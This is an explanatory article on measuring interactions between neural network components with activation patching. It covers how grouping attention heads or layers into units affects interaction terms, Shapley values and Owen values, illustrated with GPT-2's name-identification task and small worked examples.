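# Grouping neural network components into coarser units to measure their interactions

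## Interactions between components, and why there are too many to measure

Researchers find out what a part of a trained neural network does by switching it off or replacing its output, then measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Changing two parts together often has a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes, so a full account of a network has to cover combinations as well as single parts. A network with n parts has 2^n combinations, which for most networks is far too many to measure.

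One remedy is to treat each group of components as a single part. A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can intervene on separately. A unit is whatever an experiment treats as indivisible, either one component or a group of them. A grouping divides the components into non-overlapping groups, each of which serves as a unit.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture of current language models. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. The stream runs from the network's input to its output, and every other part of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as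 the next token.

The network is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between token positions. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the computation of a layer as two sums, which for a layer with 12 heads are:

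z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

x′ = z + MLP(z)

Here x is the residual stream as it enters the layer, each h is one head, and x′ is the stream that enters the next layer. Many of these studies use GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 that has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across its 12 layers. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so L9H6 is head 6 of layer 9.

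Smaller components include neurons and features. A neuron is a unit in an MLP block that outputs a single number. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few such directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones.

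### Activation patching on the name task

A standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does this and described a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think performs a task.

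The model's score is its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 sentences the mean was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

Activation patching needs a second prompt that lacks the information of interest. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure and put in three unrelated names, as in "After Alice and Bob went to the shop, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe patching as three runs of the model. In the version that tests what a component contributes to the intact model, they are:

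1. Run the model on the original ("clean") prompt and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the altered ("corrupted") prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved in step 2. Everything downstream of the component then recomputes from the altered stream.

A component's effect is the logit difference in step 1 minus the logit difference in step 3. Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged this effect over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small and found it was largest for head L8H6, where patching lowers the logit difference by 1.21.

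Patching in this direction, with corrupted values put into a clean run, is called noising. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. The two methods can rank components very differently. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small both ways on IOI, the rank correlation was 0.919 for corrupted prompts that swapped the two names and 0.509 for prompts with three random names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15.

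A component's measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Some researchers overwrite with zeros. Wang and colleagues used the component's average over the three-name prompts, because zero is an arbitrary value that may make later components behave abnormally, and they found that zeroing gave noisy results. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares denoising with zeroing at the same sites of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two scores differ on all five test instances, by 0.224 to 0.852. A component's effect is therefore specific to a pair of prompts and a patching method, and so is every interaction computed from such effects.

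Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to other output measures because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. Probability is nonlinear, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If probability were the measure, two unrelated heads would often appear to interact merely because of this nonlinearity.

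### Effects and interactions of sets

Noising extends directly to several components at once. Write e(C) for the drop in the logit difference when the experimenter patches every component in the set C. If components contributed independently, e(C) would equal the sum of the separate effects. The interaction m(S) measures how far a set S departs from this. It is the part of the joint effect of S that the smaller sets inside S do not account for. For a single component, m is its own effect. For two components A and B,

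m(A,B) = e(A,B) − e(A) − e(B),

and for three,

m(A,B,C) = e(A,B,C) − e(A,B) − e(A,C) − e(B,C) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C).

In general, m(S) is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|R|) · e(R) over all subsets R of S, where |S| is the number of components in S. The effect e(C) is then the sum of the interactions m(S) over all non-empty subsets S of C. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching. Game theorists have called the same quantity m(S) the Harsanyi dividend since the 1960s. It is the extra amount that a group of players earns beyond what its subgroups earn.

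To see what the sign of the interaction between two heads means, suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and drops to 0 when both heads are disabled.

| Relation between heads A and B | e(A) | e(B) | e(A,B) | m(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| In series: the task needs both | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Independent: each contributes 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Two redundant components have a positive interaction, because patching both does more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is negative if the components work only in series, because after one is patched, patching the other does no further damage.

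Measured values are smaller and less clean. Heads L9H9 and L10H6 of GPT-2 small both copy the correct name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that patching them separately lowers the logit difference by 0.294 and 0.177. The interaction is +0.060, so patching both lowers it by about 0.53. They also examined 36 pairs in which an earlier head detects, or helps detect, the repeated name and a later head passes that information on. All 36 interactions were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503.

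Redundancy produces a positive interaction, but other arrangements can too. Head L10H7 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so patching it helps, and its effect is −1.25. When L8H6 is also patched, the effect of L10H7 shrinks to −0.62. The interaction is about +0.63, even though the two heads do different jobs and one does its harm largely through the other.

Interactions have two sources. The first is that one component can act through another, as when head B's input includes head A's output. Patching B then also removes A's effect through B, so the two effects overlap. This would happen even in a fully linear network. The second source is nonlinearity. Two heads may add their outputs to the residual stream independently, but the response of later attention patterns, MLP blocks and normalisation steps to both changes together is not the sum of their responses to each change alone.

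The sign of an interaction also depends on whether we measure what the model loses as components are removed, as e(C) does, or what it gains as they are restored. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) notes that researchers who explain predictions by their input features usually read a positive interaction as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, the opposite of the convention here. Their signs are reversed because they measure gains as features are added. In the redundant pair above, restoring A, B or both gains 4 each time, so the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives the general relation between the two measures. If v(K) is the output with only the components in K intact and D is the set of all components, the loss from removing a set C is v(D) − v(D without C).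 Game theorists call this loss, as a function of C, the dual of v.

Measuring only pairs would be manageable, but it can miss interactions among larger groups. For example, if any one of three heads can do the whole job, patching one or two of them has no effect. All single effects and pair interactions are then zero, and the entire loss of 4 from patching all three appears only in m(A,B,C). Aghilar and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a model that computes whether the number of ones among three binary inputs is odd. Knowing one or two of the inputs leaves both answers equally likely, so every pair interaction is zero when they add inputs one by one.

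Wang and colleagues knocked out each MLP block in GPT-2 small individually and found that none except the first played a large part in the IOI task. When they knocked out all eleven later blocks together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1. This drop of about 4.7 is the sum of eleven single effects and 2,036 interactions among the blocks, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

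### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, summarizes these many interactions with one number per component. It is the amount a component adds to the total effect when components are patched one after another, averaged over all possible orders. The values of all components sum to the effect of patching everything. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list this as one of four properties that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. The other three are that a component that never adds anything gets zero, that interchangeable components get equal values, and that a component's value for the sum of two effects is the sum of its values for each effect.

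There is an equivalent description in terms of interactions. Each m(S) enters the running total at the moment when the last member of S is patched. In a random order every member is equally likely to come last, so on average each receives an equal share:

Shapley value of i = sum of m(S) / |S| over all sets S that contain i.

In an example from Rozemberczki and colleagues, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together earn 18, players 1 and 3 earn 21, players 2 and 3 earn 23, and all three earn 25. The only pair with a non-zero interaction is players 2 and 3, at −2, and the interaction of all three is −5. Each interaction is split equally among its players, so player 1 gets 7 − 5/3 = 5⅓, player 2 gets 11 − 1 − 5/3 = 8⅓ and player 3 gets 14 − 1 − 5/3 = 11⅓. These shares sum to 25 and equal the averages over the six orders.

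Equal sharing discards much of the information about how components interact. In the table of head pairs, both heads have a Shapley value of 2 whether they are redundant, in series or independent. The value is also the same for a game and its dual, so it does not depend on whether one counts gains or losses, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish redundant heads from heads in series. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe choosing such a value as choosing how to summarise 2^d numbers in d numbers. They think the four properties justify little in machine learning, because the properties constrain the summary but do not determine what the experimenter should measure.

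### Counting the sets

To compute every interaction exactly, an experimenter has to measure every set. The number of sets doubles with each added unit.

| Units | Pairs | Triples | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2^144 |
| 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 325 | 2,600 | 67,108,864 |
| 12 layers | 66 | 220 | 4,096 |
| 10 heads | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 7 groups of heads | 21 | 35 | 128 |

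Each entry requires one patched run per prompt, and a study averages over hundreds or thousands of prompts. Measuring all pairs of heads is feasible in a model of this size, and measuring all triples is possible but slow. Measuring every subset is not feasible, because there are 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43, and testing a billion a second would take about 7 × 10^26 years. Aghilar and colleagues, however, measured every subset of ten heads from the IOI task. Wang and colleagues considered a search over all subsets of their circuit intractable and sampled instead.

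Sampling works well for the Shapley value. The usual method, which Rozemberczki and colleagues describe, averages over random orders. But this gives only 144 averages, and the individual interactions remain unknown. Interactions among many heads are also hard to measure precisely, even when an experimenter knows which one to look for. An interaction among ten heads is a signed sum of 1,023 effects, and if their errors are independent, the error of the sum is about 32 times that of a single effect. Aghilar and colleagues reduce this problem for pairs by using the same replacement values in all the measurements for an interaction, so that part of the noise cancels.

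Grouping reduces the number of units instead. If the experimenter always patches the 12 heads of a layer together, GPT-2 small has 12 units and 4,096 sets of units, and a single computer can measure them all. With seven groups of heads, there are only 128 sets. The definitions of e, m and the Shapley value stay the same, except that they apply to groups instead of components. This smaller problem is the grouped game, which game theorists call the quotient game, and its results are exact for the chosen groups.

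Grouping hides the separate effects and interactions of the components within each group. Patching a whole group measures only its total effect, which is the sum of its members' own effects and all the interactions among them. A head that raises the logit difference by 1 and a head that lowers it by 1 can form a group with no effect. Two redundant heads in the same group look like one important unit, but if they are in different groups, both groups can look dispensable when patched one at a time. The results therefore depend partly on how the experimenter chose the groups, and there are about 10^118 ways to divide 144 heads into seven groups.

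## A four-component example of what merging hides and reveals

A small example shows how much the choice of groups can change a result. It has four components, a, b, c and d. They have 15 possible interactions, if the effect of a single component counts as an interaction of one. Seven of these are non-zero:

m(a) = 1, m(b) = 1, m(c) = 3, m(d) = 3

m(ab) = 4, m(ac) = 2, m(bd) = −2

Here ab stands for the set of a and b. The seven numbers sum to 12, so patching all four components lowers the logit difference by 12. Patching them one at a time gives effects of 1, 1, 3 and 3, which sum to 8. The remaining 4 is the net contribution of the three pairs.

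### Interactions between groups

For the grouped game, write E(R) for the drop in the logit difference when the experimenter patches every component in a set of groups R. The interaction M(T) of a set of groups T follows from E exactly as m follows from e, so M of a single group is the group's own effect. Each M is a sum of interactions among components:

M(T) is the sum of m(S) over all sets S whose members all belong to groups in T, with at least one member from each group.

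The proof sorts the sets of components by the groups they touch.

1. E(R) is the joint effect of all components in the groups of R. It is therefore the sum of m(S) over every S that lies inside those groups.
2. Let t(S) be the set of groups in which S has a member. S lies inside the groups of R exactly when R includes all of t(S).
3. By definition, M(T) is the sum of (−1)^(|T|−|R|) · E(R) over all subsets R of T. In this sum, m(S) appears once for every R that includes t(S), each time with a plus or minus sign.
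4. If t(S) = T, the only such R is T itself, and m(S) appears once with a plus sign. If t(S) leaves out k of the groups in T, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k = 0 and m(S) drops out.

A group's own effect therefore includes every interaction among its members. The interaction between two groups is the sum of all interactions involving members of both, both positive and negative. The effect of a layer with 12 heads is a sum of 4,095 terms, and the interaction between two such layers is a sum of 16,769,025 terms.

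Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, derive a closely related result for the case where one group merges and all other players stay separate. If q of the t players in an interaction belong to the merged group, the group's Shapley value includes 1/(t − q + 1) of that interaction, because the q members now count as one player.

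Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction between two groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the 26 in the IOI circuit and the remaining 118. Patching the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, patching the other heads lowers it by 1.44, and patching all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The interaction is −2.52. The other heads help the model while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is patched, patching them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

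### Three ways to pair four components

There are three ways to divide the four components into two pairs.

| Grouping | Effect of first group | Effect of second group | Interaction between groups | Crossing interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab\|cd | 6 | 6 | 0 | m(ac) = 2, m(bd) = −2 |
| ac\|bd | 6 | 2 | 4 | m(ab) = 4 |
| ad\|bc | 4 | 4 | 4 | m(ab) = 4, m(ac) = 2, m(bd) = −2 |

Under ab|cd, the system looks additive because two interactions between the groups cancel. Each group has an effect of 6 and the total is 12, so an experimenter would probably conclude that the model has two independent parts of equal importance. The grouping also hides that most of the effect of ab comes from the interaction between a and b, while c and d do not interact.

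Under ac|bd, the first group looks three times as important as the second, and the groups interact strongly. Their interaction is 4, which is exactly m(ab), so here the grouped result correctly measures one pair of components. Under ad|bc, the interaction is also 4, but it is the sum of 4, 2 and −2.

All three sets of measurements are exact, and they differ because they measure different things. Splitting one group can be enough to show the difference. If the experimenter keeps ab together but patches c and d separately, the interaction is 2 between ab and c and −2 between ab and d. This takes seven measurements instead of three.

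Merging can also reveal redundancy between components. When patched alone, a and b score 1 each and look a third as important as c or d. An experimenter who dropped every component with an effect below 2 would drop both, and the logit difference would fall by 6, half of the total. If a and b share a group, patching that group reveals their joint effect of 6. Under ac|bd and ad|bc, the two groups' effects sum to only 8, and the redundancy appears only when the experimenter patches both groups together.

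### Shapley values of merged groups

The Shapley value is less sensitive to the grouping, so it is a poor test of whether the grouping has hidden something. The four components have Shapley values of 4, 2, 4 and 2, and in all three groupings each group's value is the sum of its members' values. For example, the Shapley value of ac is its own effect of 6 plus half of the interaction of 4, which gives 8, the same as 4 + 4.

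Merging a group's members doesn't change the group's total share in any game where only pairs interact, as Kępczyński and Skibski show. Merged or not, the group gets the whole interaction of a pair inside it and half the interaction of a pair that crosses its boundary. The total can change when three or more components interact together. If two members of a group have a three-way interaction with one outsider, the merged group gets 1/2 of it, while the two members would together get 2/3 as separate players.

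Kępczyński and Skibski also give an example where two different pairs have the same Shapley value after merging. Players A and B produce one unit of a good if they cooperate, and players C and D produce another. If A and B merge, the new player can produce one unit alone. If A and C merge, the new player has a half share in each unit. The Shapley value of the merged player is 1 in both cases, although removing A and B destroys one unit and removing A and C destroys both.

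The full list of M values distinguishes the two cases. Merging A and B leaves a player with an own effect of 1, whereas merging A and C leaves a player with no effect of its own and two interactions of 1. The Shapley value is the same in both cases. Kępczyński and Skibski propose instead removing the members of a group one at a time and adding up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. This gives 1/2 for A and B and 1 for A and C. The calculation needs the interactions of the separate members, so an experimenter cannot do it from the grouped game alone.

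### A helper and a suppressor

The other two components, a helper h and a suppressor s, do not interact with anything. The helper has an effect of +3 and the suppressor has an effect of −3, so patching s raises the logit difference. If the experimenter merges them, the group has an effect of 0 and an interaction of 0 with every other group, just as a pair of components that do nothing would.

This result is good enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to remove parts of the model without changing its average score on this task can remove h and s together. But it is misleading as an account of how the model works, because h and s have effects as large as those of c and d. Their effects may also fail to cancel on other prompts, if those prompts activate only one of the two. GPT-2 small has heads that oppose each other in this way on the IOI task.

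Placing h and s in different groups, with s joining a and b and h joining c and d, changes the effects of the two groups from 6 and 6 to 3 and 9. The second group now looks three times as important as the first, although a, b, c and d have not changed.

### When a grouping loses nothing

Whether a grouping loses relevant information depends on what the experimenter wants to know. An engineer who will only keep or delete whole layers can ignore what happens inside each one, so grouping components by layer loses nothing the engineer needs. The same grouping can hide relevant information if the conclusions concern single components.

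The grouped game alone determines every m if the members of each group are mutually dependent. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) defines two players as mutually dependent if every non-zero interaction that contains one also contains the other. Each M(T) then has only one non-zero term, so nothing can cancel. Two perfectly redundant heads are mutually dependent, because patching one has no effect unless the experimenter also patches the other.

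If the members of a group don't interact, the group's effect is the sum of their individual effects. Patching each member once then recovers all the detail about the group that was missing from the merged measurement. The helper and the suppressor don't interact, so two further measurements are enough to find them. Interactions between groups may still be mixtures. In ad|bc, neither group has an internal interaction, but the interaction of 4 between the groups combines the interactions of three different pairs.

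The opposite case is a grouping with no interactions between groups. *Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) analyses a game in which firms belong to technological sectors and proves that every interaction between sectors is zero. In its example with ten firms, only 19 of the 1,023 possible interactions are non-zero. When groups don't interact, each can be measured separately, so finding every interaction among 20 components in two groups of ten takes 2,046 measurements instead of 1,048,575.

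Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove a related result in *groupShapley* for models that predict from input features. The Shapley value of a group of features equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent.

It is harder to show that no interaction crosses between two groups. M = 0 is necessary but not sufficient, since M is also 0 for ab|cd, where an interaction does cross.

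### Checking what a group contains

Comparing a group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects is a check that takes little compute. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, use this difference to report how strongly a group of input features interacts. In the four-component example, the two groups that looked alike have different values, 6 − 2 = 4 for ab and 6 − 6 = 0 for cd.

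In one case, Xu and colleagues apply their method, iSHAP, to a model that predicts whether hospitalised Covid-19 patients survive. For a 55-year-old patient with diabetes and hypertension, iSHAP puts age and the two conditions in one group. The separate effects of the three features add 10.2 percentage points to the predicted chance of survival, and their interaction adds another 18.6. Xu and colleagues explain that the two conditions lower the predicted chance less in a patient of this age than in the older patients who make up most of the data. They also ran a method that lists every subset of features separately. It gives the three pairs in this group interactions of +7.8, +4.8 and +4.5, which sum to +17.1, close to the 18.6 that iSHAP gives the whole group.

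In a group of two, the difference between the group's effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction itself. In a larger group, it is the sum of all the interactions inside the group, which can be small or zero even when the individual interactions are not. If all four components of the example are merged, the group's effect is 12 and the separate effects sum to 8. The difference is 4, the sum of interactions of 4, +2 and −2. If m(ab) were 0 instead of 4, the group's effect would be 8 and the difference would be 0, because the remaining interactions of +2 and −2 would cancel.

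Splitting the group may not expose them. With m(ab) = 0, the splits ab|cd and ad|bc show nothing unusual, because each pair has the effect expected from its members' separate effects. Only the split ac|bd exposes them, because ac has an effect of 6 instead of the expected 4, and bd has an effect of 2 instead of 4.

A more dependable check is to patch all members except one and subtract the result from the effect of the whole group. This gives the effect of the remaining member when all the others are patched. In the same example with m(ab) = 0, the results for a, b, c and d are 3, −1, 5 and 1, which all differ from the 1, 1, 3 and 3 measured when each is patched alone. The check requires one additional measurement per member, and it can still fail if two of a component's interactions cancel each other.

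The check also fails to detect the helper and the suppressor. They do not interact, so their effects are +3 and −3 in any context, and their joint effect of 0 equals the sum of their separate effects. To find them, the experimenter has to look at the separate effects or add their absolute values, which gives 6.

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, use absolute values to measure whether a set of input variables forms a natural unit. They show that the sum of the members' Shapley values differs from their own measure of the group's importance because of interactions that involve some members but not all. One of their scores, Q, compares the total size of the interactions that include the whole group with the total size of all interactions that include any of its members. Each interaction is weighted by the fraction of its variables that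 belong to the group. Q ranges from 0 to 1, and positive and negative interactions can't cancel because only their sizes count.

For the four-component example, the formula gives 4/8 = 0.5 for ab and 0 for cd, since no interaction contains both c and d. The pairs ac and bd each score 0.25. The score therefore supports merging a and b but gives no reason to merge c and d, even though ab|cd is the grouping that makes the system look additive.

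Zheng and colleagues trained networks to reproduce 20 functions with known interactions, then tested Q on them. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that the true interactions always included in full and 0.013 for groups that they included only in part. In a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the name "Blair Witch" in half, scored 0.425.

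Q takes a lot of computation because it requires the individual interactions. Zheng and colleagues limited each sentence to ten words so that they could compute these interactions. An experimenter who has measured them all no longer needs to group the components to save time, so Q is most useful for testing a kind of grouping on small cases before applying it to large ones.

### Choosing groups that interact little

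Instead of checking a grouping afterwards, an experimenter can search for groups with little or no interaction between them. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, do this for the input features of a model. Their test for an interaction between two sets of features is the same calculation as M for two groups, and it counts any value above a threshold as an interaction. The algorithm works as follows:

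1. Start a group with the first feature and test it against all remaining features as one block.
2. If they interact, split the block in half and test each half. Keep halving until the tests have isolated the single features that interact with the group, and add these to it.
3. Test the enlarged group against the features that remain, and repeat until no more join.
4. Close the group and start a new one with the next unused feature.

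The number of tests grows as n log n, so 144 heads would need on the order of a thousand, compared with 10,296 for all pairs. Once no interactions cross between groups, each group adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the groups join. Sivill and Flach prove that a group's Shapley value is then its own effect, so one measurement per group is enough.

Sivill and Flach tried the method on three artificial functions of seven features, and it recovered the correct groups every time. Its average error was 0 on all three, compared with 0.335, 1.143 and 0.540 for ordinary Shapley values. The size of this gap means little, because they defined the correct answer for each feature as the value of its whole group, which makes any method that divides the value among the members wrong by definition. The recovery of the groups is better evidence that the method works.

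On the four-component example, the algorithm puts everything into one group. Component a has a total interaction of 6 with the block bcd, so the algorithm halves the block and finds b and c, which join a. The group abc then has an interaction of −2 with d, so d joins too. The result is correct, since a chain of interactions connects all four components, but it saves nothing. Sivill and Flach acknowledge the same problem for functions such as the product of three features. This problem would probably be common among the heads of a transformer, because nonlinear steps follow them. A higher threshold would break up the group, but the result would then depend on the threshold. Sivill and Flach found that the groups varied widely with the threshold when they took correlations between features into account.

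Testing a whole block at once can also miss interactions that cancel. If m(ab) were −2 instead of 4, the interactions of a with b and c would sum to zero. The first test would detect no interaction, and the algorithm would wrongly close a as a group of its own. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network, but the same error occurs if the sum merely falls below the threshold.

Xu and colleagues accept some interaction between groups in exchange for smaller ones. iSHAP looks for the grouping that minimises

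(total effect − sum of the groups' effects)² + λ · (number of pairs that share a group),

where λ sets the penalty for large groups. To reduce the number of candidates, it first tests every pair of features for an interaction, averaged over many settings of the other features. It then considers only groups whose members are linked by a chain of interacting pairs. On a dataset of credit decisions, the resulting explanations predicted the model's output on recombined inputs with an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for methods that score features singly or list every subset.

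The first term of the formula compares only totals. The grouping ab|c|d has effects of 6, 3 and 3, which sum to exactly 12. With a penalty of 1 · λ, it is the best grouping for any λ between 0 and 16, even though ab has interactions of +2 with c and −2 with d. The preliminary tests of pairs would still detect both interactions, so a user can find them by checking those results as well as the final groups.

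## Owen values: dividing credit between and within groups

Merging components into groups makes exact measurement possible, but only whole groups receive credit. The Owen value also gives credit to each member. Guillermo Owen introduced it in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions* (1977) for games in which some players are more likely to act together than others. It first divides the total effect among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. In a transformer, the groups could be layers and the members the heads in each layer.

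### The group Shapley value and the Owen value

The first step uses the Shapley value of the grouped game, or group Shapley value. With three heads in the groups ab and c, the group Shapley value of ab is

½ · e(ab) + ½ · [e(abc) − e(c)].

The first term covers the case where the experimenter patches ab before c, and the second covers the case where c comes first. The experimenter never patches a or b alone. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use an example of this size to show where the two values part. The group Shapley value stops at the group, while the Owen value splits the group's amount further. Head a receives

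¼ · e(a) + ¼ · [e(ab) − e(b)] + ¼ · [e(ac) − e(c)] + ¼ · [e(abc) − e(bc)].

The ordinary Shapley value of a averages the same four added effects, but with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

The different weights come from a restriction on the order of patching. The Shapley value averages over all orders, whereas the Owen value uses only those in which the members of each group come directly after one another. With the grouping ab|c, the orders abc, bac, cab and cba qualify. The orders acb and bca do not, because c separates a from b. In general, the calculation works as follows:

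1. Put the groups in a random order.
2. Put the members of each group in a random order.
3. Patch the components one after another in the resulting order, and record how much each adds to the total effect.
4. Average each component's added effect over all such orders.

Written as a formula, the Owen value of component i is the sum, over all T and K, of

[|T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g!] · [|K|! (h − |K| − 1)! / h!] · [e(T, K and i) − e(T and K)].

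Here T is any set of groups other than i's own, and K is any set of other members of i's group. There are g groups, and i's group has h members. The first factor is the probability that exactly the groups in T come before i's group. The second is the probability that exactly the members in K come before i within the group.

The Owen value is simpler to describe in terms of interactions. It divides m(S) equally among the groups that contain members of S, then divides each group's share equally among its members in S. This is because, as with the Shapley value, m(S) goes to whichever member of S comes last in the ordering. Each of those groups is equally likely to come last, and so is each member of S within its group.

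### Three redundant heads

Suppose any one of three heads, a, b and c, can do a job alone, so patching one or two has no effect and patching all three lowers the logit difference by 6. The only non-zero interaction is then m(abc) = 6.

| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Owen value, ab\|c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Owen value, ac\|b | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Owen value, a\|bc | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

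The head that comes last in an order gets the whole effect of 6. Under the grouping ab|c, head c is last in two of the four permitted orders, so it gets 3, while a and b are each last in one and get 1.5. The group Shapley value is 3 for ab and 3 for c.

The three heads are interchangeable, and the measured effects are the same in every row. Head c is the most important head under ab|c and one of the two least important under a|bc only because the experimenter grouped the heads differently. This can be reasonable in a negotiation, where a and b bargain as one party. In a network, c's extra credit is meaningful only if the experimenter has an independent reason to treat a and b as a pair.

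The Owen value, like the Shapley value, is the same for redundant heads as for heads in series. If the task needs all three heads, patching any one of them produces the whole effect of 6, so the head patched first gets all the credit. Reversing a permitted order gives another permitted order, so each head comes first as often as it comes last, and all the numbers in the table stay the same.

A component's Owen value can change even when the experimenter regroups only the other components. Wiese (2010) shows this in *Applied cooperative game theory* with apex games, in which one strong player wins with the help of any weak player, and the weak players can win without the strong one only if they all cooperate. In an equivalent patching experiment with four heads, the logit difference would fall by 1 if the experimenter patched the apex head and at least one other, or all three others. The apex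 head adds this effect when it is patched after some but not all of the others. If the apex head is always in a group of its own, its Owen value is 1/2 when the other three heads are also in separate groups, 1/3 when they form two groups and 0 when they form one.

Wiese also notes that the Shapley value is an average of Owen values. In the table, each head's three Owen values average to 2. Someone with no reason to prefer one of these groupings could average over all of them, but would just get the Shapley value.

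### The axioms

Owen showed that five properties determine this value. It shares with the Shapley value the rules on totals, on components that never add anything and on sums of effects. Two further rules replace the Shapley value's equal treatment of any two interchangeable components:

- Interchangeable members of the same group get equal values.
- Interchangeable groups get equal totals.

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, compare several such measures and confirm that the Owen value breaks the original rule, since interchangeable players in different groups can receive different amounts, as heads a and c do under ab|c.

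The rule that interchangeable groups get equal totals ignores their size. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) studies the Owen value alongside two versions that weight groups by size. If the groups ab and c divide the interaction of 6 in proportion to size, they get 4 and 2, and each head gets 2 again. Patching experiments cannot settle whether a larger group should count for more, because that choice depends on the purpose of the grouping.

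None of these properties prevents cancellation. Naudot and colleagues give a game in which player 1 alone has a value of 1, players 2 and 3 together have a value of 1, and every other combination has a value of 0. All three Shapley values are zero. For example, player 1 has an effect of +1 on its own and an interaction of −1 with each of the other two players. It receives half of each interaction, for a total of −1, which cancels its own effect. The Owen values are also zero under every grouping, because this game has no interaction of all three players.

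### When the two values agree

The Owen and Shapley values are equal if no more than two components interact at a time, because both methods then give each member of a pair half of their interaction, whether or not the two are in the same group.

The four-component example has only pairwise interactions, so its Owen values equal the Shapley values under all three groupings. They do not show that two interactions between ab and cd cancel.

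A difference between the two values is therefore evidence that at least three components interact. Comparing the two could be a useful check on a study that measures only pairs. If the values are sampled, the experimenter also has to check that the difference is larger than the sampling error.

Owen and Shapley values can be equal even when three or more heads interact. Both methods give each head a third of a three-head interaction if the heads are all in one group or all in different groups. Only a split of two and one changes the shares. Both methods also give each head a quarter of a four-head interaction that is split two and two. In general, the shares stay the same whenever an interaction has equally many members in every group it includes. The differences from several uneven interactions can also cancel. Trying several groupings makes the test less likely to miss an interaction, but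 each grouping needs new measurements.

### Groups within groups

*A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (Winter, 1989) extends the Owen value to nested groupings. Owen had already suggested the idea, with the example of a clan whose members unite against the rest of their union. In a transformer, the levels could be blocks of neighbouring layers, single layers and single heads.

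The patching order must now keep the members of each group together at every level. Each interaction is divided equally among the largest groups it involves, then each group's share is divided equally among the smaller groups inside it that the interaction involves, and so on down to the components. With only one level of groups, this gives the Owen value.

Suppose that four heads are fully redundant, with m(abcd) = 12 and no other interaction. Each has a Shapley value of 3. If the top level separates d from abc, and the next separates c from ab, d gets 6, c gets 3, and a and b get 1.5 each. The head that splits off first gets four times as much as a or b, although all four have the same function. If the top level instead separates ab from cd, each head gets 3, so the values under this hierarchy don't reveal the four-way interaction.

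Nesting the groups still doesn't change how a pairwise interaction is divided. Two heads belong to the same group down to some level, and where they separate, each receives half of their interaction. Nested values have mostly been used to explain image classifiers. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) and *ShapBPT* (2026) apply them to regions of an image and the pixels inside them.

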